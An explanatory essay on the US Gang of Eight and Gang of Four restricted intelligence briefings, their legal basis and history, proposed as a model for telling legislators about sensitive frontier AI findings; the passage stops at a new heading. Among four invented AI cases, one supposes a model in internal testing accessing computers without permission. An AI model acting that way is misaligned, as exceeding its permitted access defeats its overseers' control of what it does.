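# Gang of Eight briefings as a model for telling legislators about sensitive AI findings

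## Why legislatures are told some secrets and not others

A legislature cannot supervise a programme, or write sensible law about it, without knowing that it exists. But each additional legislator or aide who learns a secret might leak it. In the United States, the best-known compromise between oversight and secrecy is the Gang of Eight, a group of eight leaders of Congress. The law ordinarily requires the president to tell two full committees about covert actions, which are operations abroad in which the government hides its role. For the most sensitive of these, the president may tell only the eight leaders.

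Congress needs secret information for ordinary work. The Congressional Research Service, in *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), lists overseeing the executive, appropriating money and making law, and adds that most of the information comes from the executive branch and can be hard to get. Congress therefore depends on the branch it is supposed to check for most of the information it needs to do so. How Congress has dealt with this since the 1940s bears on the newer problem of what to tell legislators about dangerous or commercially sensitive discoveries at the companies that build the most capable AI models.

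### Oversight by a few chairmen

Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947. Two years later it exempted the agency from disclosing its personnel, budget and operations, information Congress normally uses to oversee a department. According to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026), the Senate left supervision to two temporary subcommittees, one from its Armed Services Committee and one from Appropriations, neither with any real authority over the CIA. They met rarely and in private. Typically only the chairman and the CIA director attended, and nobody kept a record.

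This was close to a modern restricted briefing, which goes to a few named legislators instead of the committee that would normally receive it. In the 1950s, however, no such committee existed.

Mike Mansfield, a Democrat from Montana, tried to create a joint congressional committee to oversee the CIA in 1953, six months into his first Senate term. He accepted that the CIA had to keep secrets to work, but worried that once "secrecy becomes sacrosanct, it invites abuse". Leverett Saltonstall, who chaired Armed Services and had helped set up the existing oversight system, let the bill die in committee. When Mansfield's proposal finally reached a vote in 1956, President Eisenhower opposed it and implied that Congress could not keep intelligence secrets. Carl Hayden, the chairman of Appropriations, wrote that Congress had been told what it needed to know. The Senate rejected the bill by 59 votes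 to 27, and ten of its co-sponsors voted against it.

The fear of leaks was probably sincere. Richard Russell, another chairman of Armed Services, did not trust his colleagues with classified material, according to his biographer. But the chairmen also had power to lose. The Senate Historical Office describes Saltonstall as protecting sources and methods while guarding his own considerable power over the agency. Legislators gain influence from being among the few who are briefed, which may bias their views on whether to brief more of their colleagues.

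### The abuses of the 1970s and the two committees

The system of chairmen lasted until a series of scandals discredited it. In 1970 a former intelligence officer published an account of the army's secret domestic surveillance programme, and Senate investigators then found that army intelligence had infiltrated civil rights groups and spied on critics in Congress. The Watergate inquiry showed that the Nixon administration had used the CIA to obstruct the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had violated its charter by spying on anti-war activists in the United States.

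In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies, with Frank Church of Idaho leading the inquiry. The House voted for its own inquiry on 19 February, according to the CIA. The Church Committee, whose staff peaked at 150, interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents. It held most of its hearings in closed session to protect intelligence sources, but critics still complained that such inquiries damaged the agencies' security.

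The Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* describes what the investigators found. Under projects SHAMROCK and MINARET, the National Security Agency had monitored wire communications to and from the United States and passed some of the material to other agencies. Under COINTELPRO, the FBI had worked for years to disrupt and discredit groups it considered a threat to the social order. Its targets included Martin Luther King Jr. and elected officials. The committee traced such excesses to Franklin Roosevelt's administration and blamed no single party or president. It concluded that the agencies had undermined citizens' rights mainly because nobody had applied the Constitution's checks and balances. John Tower, the Republican vice-chairman, agreed that there had been excesses and that more oversight was needed,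 but warned against restraining the president's discretion more than necessary.

This is strong evidence that a few chairmen meeting alone with the CIA director had failed as a check, but much weaker evidence about how well a full committee would have done, since nobody had tried one.

Even then some senators preferred not to know. Barry Goldwater, who sat on the Church Committee, wrote to the chairman of Armed Services in January 1976 that "the less we know about the CIA", the better off the country was. The Senate's Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 to replace the proposal for a permanent committee with another temporary study. Mansfield, by then majority leader, had a small group draft a compromise, and on 19 May 1976 the Senate created what became the Select Committee on Intelligence.

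Eight of the committee's 15 seats went to members of four existing committees (Appropriations, Armed Services, Judiciary and Foreign Relations), so that the older panels would have people inside. Nobody could serve longer than eight years, because the sponsors worried that long-serving members would become apologists for the agencies. The committee had sole budget and legislative authority over the CIA but shared authority over military intelligence and the FBI with the committees already overseeing them. The resolution that created the committee also set out a process for releasing sensitive information.

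The House followed on 14 July 1977 with *H. Res. 658*, which established a Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence to oversee and study intelligence programmes, propose legislation and report to the House. This committee and its Senate counterpart are the intelligence committees.

### What the committees must hear, and the exception for eight

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the country's intelligence activities, including significant ones that have yet to begin. The president must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and what the government is doing to correct it.

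The president does not need the committees' approval before starting an operation, but they learn about it, ideally early enough to object in private or to use their powers over money and legislation.

The National Security Act does not authorise officials to withhold information from the congressional intelligence committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure. Each chamber must set up procedures to prevent leaks of the information it receives.

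For intelligence activities other than covert action, the agency concerned decides whether a matter is important enough to report, so what legislators learn still depends a good deal on its judgment. The Congressional Research Service, in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), lists the kinds of activity that a government directive treats as significant, including operations with a foreseeable risk of exposure and loss of life, and a possible widespread failure of an intelligence collection system. Once the agency decides that a matter should be reported, it generally has 14 days to notify the committees.

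Covert action has stricter rules. US law defines it as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends to keep its role hidden. The definition excludes operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as traditional diplomacy, military activity and law enforcement. The president must authorise each covert action in a presidential finding, a written decision that the operation is necessary to identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security.

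A presidential finding normally goes to both intelligence committees. If the president judges that extraordinary circumstances make it essential to limit access, it may go only to the Gang of Eight, whose members qualify by office:

- the Speaker and the minority leader of the House;
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate;
- the chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's intelligence committee.

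Four of the eight come from the committees that would otherwise have received the presidential finding, and the other four lead their parties in the House and Senate. Each party has four of the seats, regardless of which one controls Congress.

A still smaller group, the Gang of Four, includes the chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence committees but not the party leaders. The executive branch briefs these four on sensitive intelligence matters other than covert action. No statute provides for this custom, but the committees have reportedly accepted it as a way to reduce the risk of disclosure.

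### Who may see classified information

The government sorts secrets by the harm that disclosure would do. There are three levels:

| Level | Expected result of unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | damage to national security |
| Secret | serious damage |
| Top secret | exceptionally grave damage |

The agency that originates the information chooses its classification level. Some material, such as anything that would reveal intelligence sources and methods, has further restrictions.

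Most people need a security clearance to see any classified information. A clearance is a federal agency's judgement, after a background investigation, that a person is eligible for access. The holder must also have a "need to know" the particular information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) reports about 4.2 million clearance holders in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at the top secret level. The 535 voting members of Congress would add little to that total, but the comparison somewhat understates the risk of telling them. The most sensitive programmes admit only a tiny fraction of those millions, so a few dozen legislators could be a large share of everyone who knows.

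Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to see classified information. The Constitution sets the qualifications for their office, and only a constitutional amendment can add to them. By tradition, the government treats people who hold constitutional offices as trustworthy enough for access, but they must still have a need to know. Agencies supply what Congress requires for its legislative work, for instance to members of the committee that oversees a given programme, but may refuse a request from a member of another committee.

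Unlike members, congressional staff must obtain a clearance and sign a nondisclosure agreement. This matters because members rely on aides to read the material and explain it. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group the Project On Government Oversight, argues that many of those aides lack a sufficient clearance, which weakens oversight and lawmaking.

Members also have a protection that executive branch officials lack. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, senators and representatives "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The clause's main purpose is to protect the legislature's independence from intrusion by the executive or the courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017).

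The leading case on classified documents is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gravel v. United States* (1972). On the night of 29 June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska convened a subcommittee on public buildings. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a top secret Defense Department study of how the United States made decisions on Vietnam, and then placed all 47 volumes in the public record. A federal grand jury investigating the release called one of his aides, Leonard Rodberg, to testify, and Gravel went to court to block the testimony.

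The Court held that nobody could prosecute Gravel, or question him outside the Senate, for what he did at that meeting. It also held that the clause covers an aide's conduct wherever it would have covered the same conduct by the senator. But Gravel had also reportedly arranged for a private publisher, Beacon Press, to publish the papers. The clause did not protect that arrangement because private publication had no connection with the legislative process, so the grand jury could ask Rodberg about it.

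Gravel did not get his copy of the papers from a government briefing, but the ruling rested on where he read them and in what capacity. A senator who did the same with material from a briefing would have a strong claim to the same immunity. Officials who decide whom to brief have to consider that the government can prosecute a cleared official for disclosing a secret, but only colleagues can discipline a legislator who reads one into the record.

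### Four kinds of AI finding

All these rules developed around secrets that the government made or collected itself. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, produce a different kind of secret. An AI finding is something learned by testing, inspecting or investigating such a company or its models. It is unrelated to a presidential finding. Four invented cases show the range of AI findings.

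Government testers find that a model can guide someone with little training through the hard steps of making a dangerous pathogen. A full account of the test might serve as instructions.

Inspectors at another company learn that hundreds of employees could copy the weights of its best model without setting off an alarm. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. Until the company fixes the weakness, publicizing it would help thieves.

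If an investigator establishes that a model in internal testing accessed computers without permission and that the company told no one, some technical details may need to stay secret, but disclosing the incident itself would mainly embarrass the company.

In the last case, no one is at fault. A company has trained but not released a model that finds software flaws far faster than anything on sale. Competitors, investors and foreign intelligence services would like to know about it. A legislator might too, if they are drafting a computer security law based on what models could do a year ago.

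Each of these could give a legislature reason to act but could also do some harm in the wrong hands, though who would be harmed, and for how long, would vary. The US government already keeps much of its own review of frontier models secret. The question is who in a legislature should learn of such things, how soon, in how much detail, with or without cleared staff in the room, and with what freedom to act on the knowledge afterwards.

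## What the law says about briefing only eight members

Federal law specifies who in Congress must be told about a covert action, how soon and in how much detail. The rules are in section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. They are easy to misread, and even Congress's own researchers have conflated two of the section's paragraphs, which makes a restricted briefing look more temporary than it is.

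### From signature to briefing

If there is no time to write a presidential finding, the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision at once and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding must name every agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it, and disclose any planned role for outsiders not bound by US government rules. Apart from the 48-hour allowance, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. It also cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any federal statute. The law bans covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion or the media inside the United States.

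A presidential finding must ordinarily be reported in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after the president approves it and before the operation begins. To brief only the Gang of Eight, the president must determine that limiting access is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The statute does not define those circumstances, and nobody else has to agree that they exist. The president may also include other congressional leaders in the briefing.

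A president who restricts a presidential finding in this way must:

- give written reasons for limiting access;
- give the chair of each intelligence committee a signed copy of the presidential finding, as with any other covert action;
- tell all members of the committees that only the eight have received it;
- give all those members a general description of it, "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing" them;
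- keep a record of which legislators received it and when, together with the written reasons;
- within 180 days, either open it to all committee members or give reasons for continuing to limit access.

Some of these duties are weaker than they look. The law sets no deadline for the notice or the general description. Only the two chairs have a right to a signed copy, and when one party controls both chambers, both chairs are from that party. The president keeps the record of who was told and has no standing duty to send it to Congress. Still, the notice to all members is useful because a committee member who knows that a restricted presidential finding exists can at least ask about it.

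The president must notify the same people in writing of any significant later change to the operation, or any significant new undertaking under an existing presidential finding. To decide what is significant, the president must consider, among other things, whether the activity involves a serious risk of loss of life, needs wider legal authority, or could badly damage diplomatic relations if disclosed.

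### How a restriction can last indefinitely

Suppose that a president restricts a presidential finding on 4 January 2027, and then renews the restriction on the last permitted day each time.

| Date | What the president does | What the president owes the other committee members |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Reports the presidential finding to the eight, with written reasons | Notice that only the eight have it, and a general description |
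| 3 July 2027 | Sends the eight new reasons | Nothing more |
| 30 December 2027 | Sends the eight new reasons | Nothing more |
| 27 June 2028 | Sends the eight new reasons | Nothing more |
| 24 December 2028 | Sends the eight new reasons | Nothing more |

The 180 days run from the latest statement of reasons, so each renewal starts a new 180-day period. The law sets no limit on the number of renewals, and eight would be enough to keep a restriction in place for an entire four-year presidential term.

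The renewal statement goes only to the eight. Any other committee member who noted the date of the original notice could infer, after 180 days without access, that the president must have renewed the restriction, but the president does not have to tell that member why. The reasons for keeping the group small therefore go only to legislators already in it, who may value being included.

The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) wrongly says that the renewal statement goes to all committee members. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee and introduced the final wording, told the Senate that the reasons would go to the Gang of Eight. Her speech is in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act* (2010), and Brookings' *Reference Sheet on War Powers Reporting* gives the same account.

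Even so, the review has some value, because a president who wants to keep a restriction in place must give fresh reasons about twice a year and keep them on file, where a later inquiry could find them.

### When nobody in Congress hears beforehand

Section 3093 also requires a president who tells no legislator before the operation starts to "fully inform" both intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why there was no prior notice. This duty applies only if the president has reported the presidential finding to neither the committees nor the eight, so a restricted briefing does not trigger it.

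In its 2023 summary of the notification rules, however, the Congressional Research Service attaches the duty to every restricted briefing. On that reading, the full committees would be told soon after the eight. But the 180-day review would then have little purpose, since it deals with members who still lack access six months later. The service's own 2013 account treats the two routes separately. It also notes that a president who does not brief the eight cannot later limit the information to them, and must tell both committees in full.

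Briefing eight legislators can therefore keep the committees uninformed for longer than briefing none. This gives a president with a long-running secret a good reason to brief the eight, which is better than briefing nobody, but it also lets the president use a restricted briefing to avoid a fuller one.

The meaning of "timely" has been in dispute for decades. On 17 December 1986 Charles Cooper, a senior Justice Department lawyer, advised that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress. Both intelligence committees disagreed strongly, and in 1989 the Senate committee asked the new president, George H. W. Bush, to reject the opinion. He replied that he expected to give notice in advance in almost all cases and "within a few days" in the rest. He added that any longer delay would rest on his constitutional powers.

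The phrase "in a timely fashion" came up again when Congress rewrote the law in 1991. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Bush had objected to how an earlier version's explanatory statement treated it. The conferees, the members of both chambers who settled the final text, kept the phrase and printed Bush's letter in their own explanation (U.S. Congress, 2024). They interpreted the phrase as "within a few days" and rejected Cooper's view. But they conceded that if the Constitution lets a president wait longer, no statute can remove that power, and that only the courts could decide whether it does. According to a 2009 memo from Harvard's Belfer Center, Congress usually interprets the phrase as two days, which is stricter than what the conferees wrote.

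Robert Gates, whom Bush nominated to run the CIA that year, said he would consider resigning if a president withheld notice for more than a few days. This personal commitment did not bind his successors.

### From eight committees to eight people

Congress first required reports on covert action in 1974, after Watergate. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment made the president report CIA covert operations to as many as eight congressional committees "in a timely fashion". Most people took this to allow notice after the fact. Together, the committees had far more members than today's two intelligence committees, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later called the requirements burdensome.

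President Jimmy Carter went further than the statute required. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, his executive order of 24 January 1978 committed the executive branch to telling the two new intelligence committees about covert action in advance.

Carter did not do so in April 1980, when he sent a military force to free the hostages Iranian students had taken at the US embassy in Tehran the previous November. Three of the force's helicopters broke down, the commanders abandoned the mission, and another helicopter then collided with a refuelling plane, killing several of the rescuers. Carter had told neither committee beforehand because he feared a leak. The CIA director, Stansfield Turner, briefed them only afterwards.

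Many committee members sympathised with Carter. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, also from 2013, quotes one senior Republican who said that the more people knew, the greater the danger of losing lives, and "To hell with the Congress". Birch Bayh, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, was furious at being told nothing. He had been willing to keep secrets from his colleagues. When the president told him alone about certain matters, he and the vice-chairman, Barry Goldwater, sometimes kept them to themselves and sometimes told the full committee.

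Bayh suggested that future presidents might tell a small subcommittee, with perhaps five or seven members, so that oversight would not fail completely. Another Democrat, Daniel Inouye, proposed the version that became law, with eight committee and party leaders. The Senate Intelligence Committee adopted it on 6 May 1980, within two weeks of the failed rescue, and unanimously approved the bill two days later. The bill was older than the rescue attempt, but the timing suggests that the attempt led to this exception. Bayh meant it for cases where a president would otherwise tell no one in Congress, but presidents could also use it to avoid telling the full committees.

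Under the wider law, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (2004), the executive accepted detailed rules for reporting covert action in exchange for limiting the reports to the two intelligence committees. Howard Baker, a Republican senator, secured a provision making clear that Congress could not approve or veto an operation before it began.

The sponsors expected the exception to be rare, and they did not expect the president alone to decide how long each restriction would last. Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said the full committees would learn everything when the eight leaders thought it appropriate, under procedures the committees would write. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service found no general procedures for Gang of Eight briefings in the committees' rules. Congressional participants said the executive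 branch had insisted on any procedures that did exist. Congress eventually added a 180-day review, in which the president chooses whether to open access or renew the restriction.

### The standard of 1991

Congress rewrote the law in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair exposed covert dealings that the Reagan administration had kept from the committees. For the first time, the statute defined covert action, required a written presidential finding and prohibited retroactive approval. Conner writes in *Intelligence Oversight*, a monograph on the period, that the law mainly put existing reporting requirements into statute.

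The conferees also thought a president should brief only the eight when an operation was of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible ought to know about it. Because they wrote "or", an operation that endangered nobody could still qualify if it was sensitive enough, though writers on the subject often remember only the risk to life.

The congressional conferees also attached a less noticed condition. When the president limits knowledge of an operation in Congress, they expected the executive branch to limit it similarly among its own officials. This is sound, because if several hundred officials and contractors already know a secret, telling a few dozen more legislators would add little risk. The president would then need some reason other than numbers for leaving them out. A president who had also kept the secret from most of the national security staff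 would have a much better case.

Both the standard and the condition come from the statement that accompanied the bill, not from the statute itself. The statement is evidence of what Congress meant, but it does not bind the president as the statute does. Legislators would also struggle to check whether a president had met the condition, because the record that section 3093 requires covers members of Congress and not executive branch officials. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service still considered the historical record of compliance unclear. The questions it listed as open included whether presidents had limited these briefings to operations that met the standard, and whether the eight had ever used their supposed power to inform the committees.

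### The attempt to take the decision away from the president

By the late 2000s many legislators thought that George W. Bush's administration had overused restricted briefings, especially for its surveillance and interrogation programmes. In 2008 the White House threatened to veto a bill to widen notification. It said the change would undermine a "fundamental compact" between Congress and the president, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Threatens Veto of Intelligence Bill*.

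The House committee tried again in June 2009, under Barack Obama, a Democrat. Section 321 of its bill proposed to delete the paragraph on the Gang of Eight and have each intelligence committee write its own procedures for deciding when some of its members did not need to see a presidential finding. The president could limit access only if a committee had decided this, and only as its procedures allowed. The committee explained in its report that the executive branch had failed "in a number of important cases" to keep it fully and currently informed.

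The bill would also have let a legislator who received a presidential finding send a formal objection to the Director of National Intelligence, who would have 48 hours to pass it to the president. Within 30 days, the president would have to give the committees the record of who had been told. Members would be entitled to learn about the legal advice behind an operation, including dissenting views.

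The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2009), issued on 8 July, said that the Obama administration "strongly objects" to section 321 and that the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto. It too invoked a "fundamental compact", as well as a decades-old tradition of cooperation, and it argued that the section would force the president to disclose confidential legal advice. The appeal to tradition was weaker than it sounded, because the arrangement dated only from 1980 and Congress had already elaborated on it in 1991 (Federation of American Scientists, 2009, drawing on the Congressional Research Service).

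Because section 321 combined two changes, the first veto threat does not show how much the administration minded losing control over who was briefed. Later events are better evidence. The House restored the Gang of Eight, added new notification requirements, and passed the weakened bill by 235 votes to 168 on 26 February 2010 (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2010). The White House renewed its threat in March. Common Dreams (2010), an opinion site, quoted *The Washington Post* as reporting that the White House objected to a provision increasing the number of lawmakers told about covert operations.

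The two sides settled in September, partly by qualifying a requirement in earlier drafts that the president give all committee members a general description of a restricted operation. In the final text, the description had to be "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing" them. Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, wrote in a letter of 27 September, printed in the Congressional Record, that the administration had threatened to veto similar language but that the added words gave the president enough flexibility.

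Feinstein attached more weight to the description than Litt did. She told the Senate that it carried out an idea from 1980, that a restriction should protect certain sensitive aspects of an operation, not shield an entire programme from the full committees. When Obama signed the bill on 7 October, the White House's *Statement by the President on the Intelligence Authorization Act* (2010) repeated Litt's interpretation. The law's text supports that interpretation better than Feinstein's, because it ties the description to the president's own reasons for secrecy. A president with strong reasons could presumably reduce the description to a sentence or two.

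Congress thus gained the notice, the general description, the review and the written reasons, but the president still decides whether to brief only eight members. The only substantial addition to section 3093 since then is a 2014 requirement that the president have a plan for responding if each type of covert activity becomes public.

### Briefings outside the statute

These rules apply only to covert action. The custom of briefing the Gang of Four, mostly about programmes that collect information, is older than the intelligence committees. Before 1980 officials also used small briefings for covert action, and observers described those briefings as oral and often cursory. Since the Gang of Eight was created, Gang of Four briefings have mainly covered matters other than covert action. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two House members of the four have sometimes told their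 party leaders what they heard.

Some critics call the practice unlawful because no statute provides for it. Officials reply that the general duty to inform the committees applies only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". James Clapper, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, said this gave him some latitude in how to inform the committee, but not in whether to inform it. Leon Panetta, as nominee for CIA director, said he would try to agree with the committees' leaders on when to brief the other members.

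The clause is weak support for a standing custom of excluding most of a committee from briefings. When Congress adopted the 1980 version, the accompanying report said that officials might withhold certain sensitive aspects of an operation "in extremely rare circumstances". That could justify omitting a detail from a briefing to the full committee, but it is harder to read as permission to exclude most members. However, the committees' leaders have generally accepted the practice for decades.

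A Gang of Four briefing also lacks the safeguards that Congress added in 2010. David Petraeus, at his confirmation as CIA director in 2011, said that "any limited notification" had to be reconsidered within 180 days, but section 3093 requires this only for covert action. His own resignation showed how much depends on custom. He stepped down over an extramarital affair on 9 November 2012, after an FBI investigation that began with the possible hacking of his email account. Intelligence leaders in Congress would traditionally have had a private briefing before the public announcement, but this time they did not. Feinstein called for an investigation into why the FBI had not told the committees. It was unclear that anyone had broken a rule, because an affair is not an intelligence activity.

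The Congressional Research Service noted in its 2023 summary that officials also brief the Gang of Eight on particularly sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action, although the statute does not mention this practice. This has caused trouble when a president relies on the statutory exception for a programme that may not fall under it, as some members complained about Bush's warrantless surveillance. According to the Belfer Center memo, they argued that the programme was not a covert action, so the president had no authority to limit briefings on it to the eight.

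Briefing only the eight about an AI finding would ordinarily have the same weak legal basis. Testing a company's model is not covert action, so section 3093 would not require the president to give written reasons for the restriction, tell the other committee members that the briefing took place, or review the restriction after 180 days.

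## What members and cleared staff can do with a briefing

The law on covert action specifies whom the president must tell, but not what those legislators may do with the information. Congress has its own detailed rules for handling ordinary classified material. Restricted briefings usually come with further limits that are not in any statute.

### Clearances, oaths and security offices

Each chamber has an office that sets standards for handling classified information. The Senate created its Office of Senate Security in 1987, and the House followed in 2005 with an office under its Sergeant at Arms. As of May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, nobody may discuss anything classified above secret in a senator's personal office, or store top secret material there. The House allows top secret material only in a room certified for the purpose. Members who want to reread a top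 secret document therefore have to go to where it is kept.

Since 1995, every member and employee of the House has had to swear an oath before seeing classified information, promising not to disclose it except as the House or its rules allow. Senators take no such oath, and an attempt in 1993 to require one in both chambers failed. The Senate has still directed its ethics committee to investigate any unauthorised disclosure of intelligence from the Senate Intelligence Committee, including by a senator. Aides risk more than members do, because they can lose their clearances or their jobs, and the Senate's security office may refer a deliberate violation to the Justice Department.

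Each House member may have two cleared aides in their personal office, but neither may hold a clearance for sensitive compartmented information. This category protects intelligence sources and methods and covers much of what the intelligence committees handle. Each senator may also have two cleared aides, or three if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services or Foreign Relations. The Congressional Research Service lists no bar on compartmented clearances for senators' aides.

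Committee staff can hold higher clearances, but the chair decides which posts need one and must make each request. An aide who works for both a committee and a member counts as personal staff, so a House member cannot get around the bar on higher clearances for personal staff by sharing an aide with the committee. On the Senate Intelligence Committee, each member in effect chooses an aide on the committee's staff, according to the R Street Institute (2018), a think tank. The House committee has had no such arrangement. In March 2016, eight of its members asked for money so that one personal aide each could get a high enough clearance to help them. Ten years later the bar was still in place. A House member who disagrees with the chair may therefore have to rely on advisers whose clearances the chair requested.

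The House Intelligence Committee also controls what other House members learn from it. Its chair, after consulting the senior minority member, may show a colleague all or part of a document, offer only a briefing, or refuse. The committee decides whether that colleague may bring a cleared aide or take notes, and the executive branch may ask it to limit access. The House Armed Services Committee is more generous. Its rules are meant to give access to any House member who asks and has a need to know. Congress therefore imposes on its own members some of the same limits they complain about in restricted briefings, though it can change its rules at any time.

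Committees may also try to control what former aides say. In 2013 the Senate committee blocked its former general counsel, Vicki Divoll, from speaking on the record to a news site about how the committee worked, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013).

### No notes and no lawyers

In January 2006, Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to President George W. Bush about a secret surveillance programme, complaining that members in a Gang of Eight briefing "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the issues with their committee colleagues. In a later account, summarised by the law blog Balkinization (2008), she said that officials had told the members not to tell anyone, including their staff, and had assured them that the programme was legal. She felt free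 to consult constitutional experts only after *The New York Times* exposed it. She then called a former CIA general counsel and got her first inkling that the programme did not comply with the surveillance statute.

Silvestre Reyes, a Democrat who later chaired the same committee, reportedly could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings under Bush either. He said this put the committee at a "huge disadvantage", because the administration and the intelligence agencies "called the shots".

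Section 3093 lets the president brief only the Gang of Eight, which explains why aides are not in the room, but it does not stop a member from taking notes or asking a cleared lawyer about the briefing afterwards. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2013 that arguably nothing in the law restricts how the committees' leaders share a restricted briefing with their members, and that apparently no statute sets procedures for cleared staff to see the information.

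Practice has also varied too much for these limits to be a legal rule. Some aides attended Gang of Four briefings on the CIA's interrogation programme, according to *Kathleen Clark on the “Right to Counsel” in Intelligence Oversight*, a 2011 post on Point of Order, a blog about congressional law. Committee staff directors have sometimes attended other Gang of Four briefings.

The limits seem to come from the executive branch, though the evidence is rather one-sided. The Congressional Research Service relied on Harman's letter when it attributed them to executive insistence, and both Harman and Reyes were Democrats describing a Republican administration. But the committees' rules do not contain the limits, and nobody has pointed to another source for them.

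Presidents do have a constitutional argument. The Supreme Court has said several times, without having to decide the point, that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes from the Constitution. Bush and Donald Trump invoked this authority when signing laws that required them to notify Congress. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022), the Court has also suggested that Congress could set classification procedures itself, and it has never directly decided how far Congress may constrain the president. A member who consulted a cleared lawyer against officials' wishes would break a condition of the briefing, but not a settled rule of law.

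Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks members should stop accepting that condition. In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight* (2011), she argued that congressional leaders had agreed for decades to keep some intelligence from aides with high-level clearances, and that this had impaired Congress's ability to understand important programmes. By "counsel" she means expert advice of any kind, not only legal. She identifies several constitutional arguments for a right to share information with such aides. She also proposes that the committees adopt rules confirming that their leaders may consult staff when oversight requires it, including on covert action. She reads the history of leaks as showing that members are a greater risk than staff.

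Clark had already written in *A New Era of Openness?* (2010) that the Justice Department's memos justifying torture and warrantless surveillance were inadequate on their face, and could stand only because so few people saw them, even within the government. If she is right, a committee lawyer with an afternoon to read the memos might have done more to expose their flaws than eight legislators listening to a summary.

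Her constitutional claim is harder to assess because no court has ruled on it. The *Gravel* decision, which extended a senator's immunity to aides, gives it some support. But protecting an aide who already knows a secret is different from giving the aide a right to learn it. Her practical proposal does not depend on the courts, since each committee can write its own rules.

Point of Order largely agreed with Clark but suggested treating covert action separately. For other restricted briefings, the four leaders could consult designated aides by default. If the executive branch wanted an exception, it would have to justify it before the briefing, and the leaders could refuse. For covert action, the committees might agree to notify the executive branch before telling any staff. If the president objected, the chair and the senior minority member might both have to agree before staff could be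 told. This seems a sensible compromise because it would give the president a chance to point out a danger the members had missed, and neither party could override the president alone.

### Objecting, and telling the committee

Nobody in Congress can veto a covert action, so a briefed member who thinks an operation is illegal or foolish has to find some other way to stop it.

The simplest option is to object. Peter Hoekstra, who led the Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee, reportedly said that he complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. Some observers think any administration would hesitate to go ahead with a plan that the briefed members opposed. But it presumably helped that Hoekstra belonged to the president's party, and a president can ignore an objection. Senator Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, wrote to the vice-president in 2003 with concerns about the surveillance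 programme, and it continued.

Objections have more weight when a whole committee makes them. In 1988 Ronald Reagan signed a presidential finding that authorised the CIA to help remove Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, by force if necessary. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 13 to 1 to have its chairman, David Boren, ask Reagan to withdraw it. The administration thought the committee was overreacting, according to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008. Even so, the administration promised to warn Noriega if it learned that groups working with the CIA planned to assassinate him.

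The promise lasted only until the following year, when President George H. W. Bush told the committee that any such understanding no longer applied, and the committee backed down. When Panamanian officers failed to overthrow Noriega that October, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, publicly blamed the committee's objections and its funding cuts for hampering the administration. Boren denied that the committee had withheld anything. Scowcroft had an interest in shifting the blame, but the episode suggests that a committee without a veto can still restrain a president, at least for a time.

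A member in a restricted briefing could seek that kind of support by telling the full committee. The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight to do this, but it is unclear whether they ever have. Birch Bayh chose to tell the Senate committee about some briefings, but those were less formal.

House members are also bound by their oath, which allows disclosure only as the House or its rules permit. Telling committee colleagues in a secure room would be fairly easy to defend, but a member who cannot consult a lawyer has to decide alone whether a disclosure is defensible.

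Members probably also fear that if they share what they hear, officials will tell them less next time. This threat is weaker for covert action, because a president who briefs nobody beforehand must fully inform both intelligence committees afterwards. When only custom requires a briefing, officials have more freedom to punish a member for sharing.

William Webster, who became CIA director in 1987 after the Iran-Contra affair, met the committees' leaders every month, which gave them a more regular way to raise concerns. Louis Stokes, who chaired the House committee, welcomed the meetings but warned that they could not replace legally required notice to the full committees.

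### Cutting off the money

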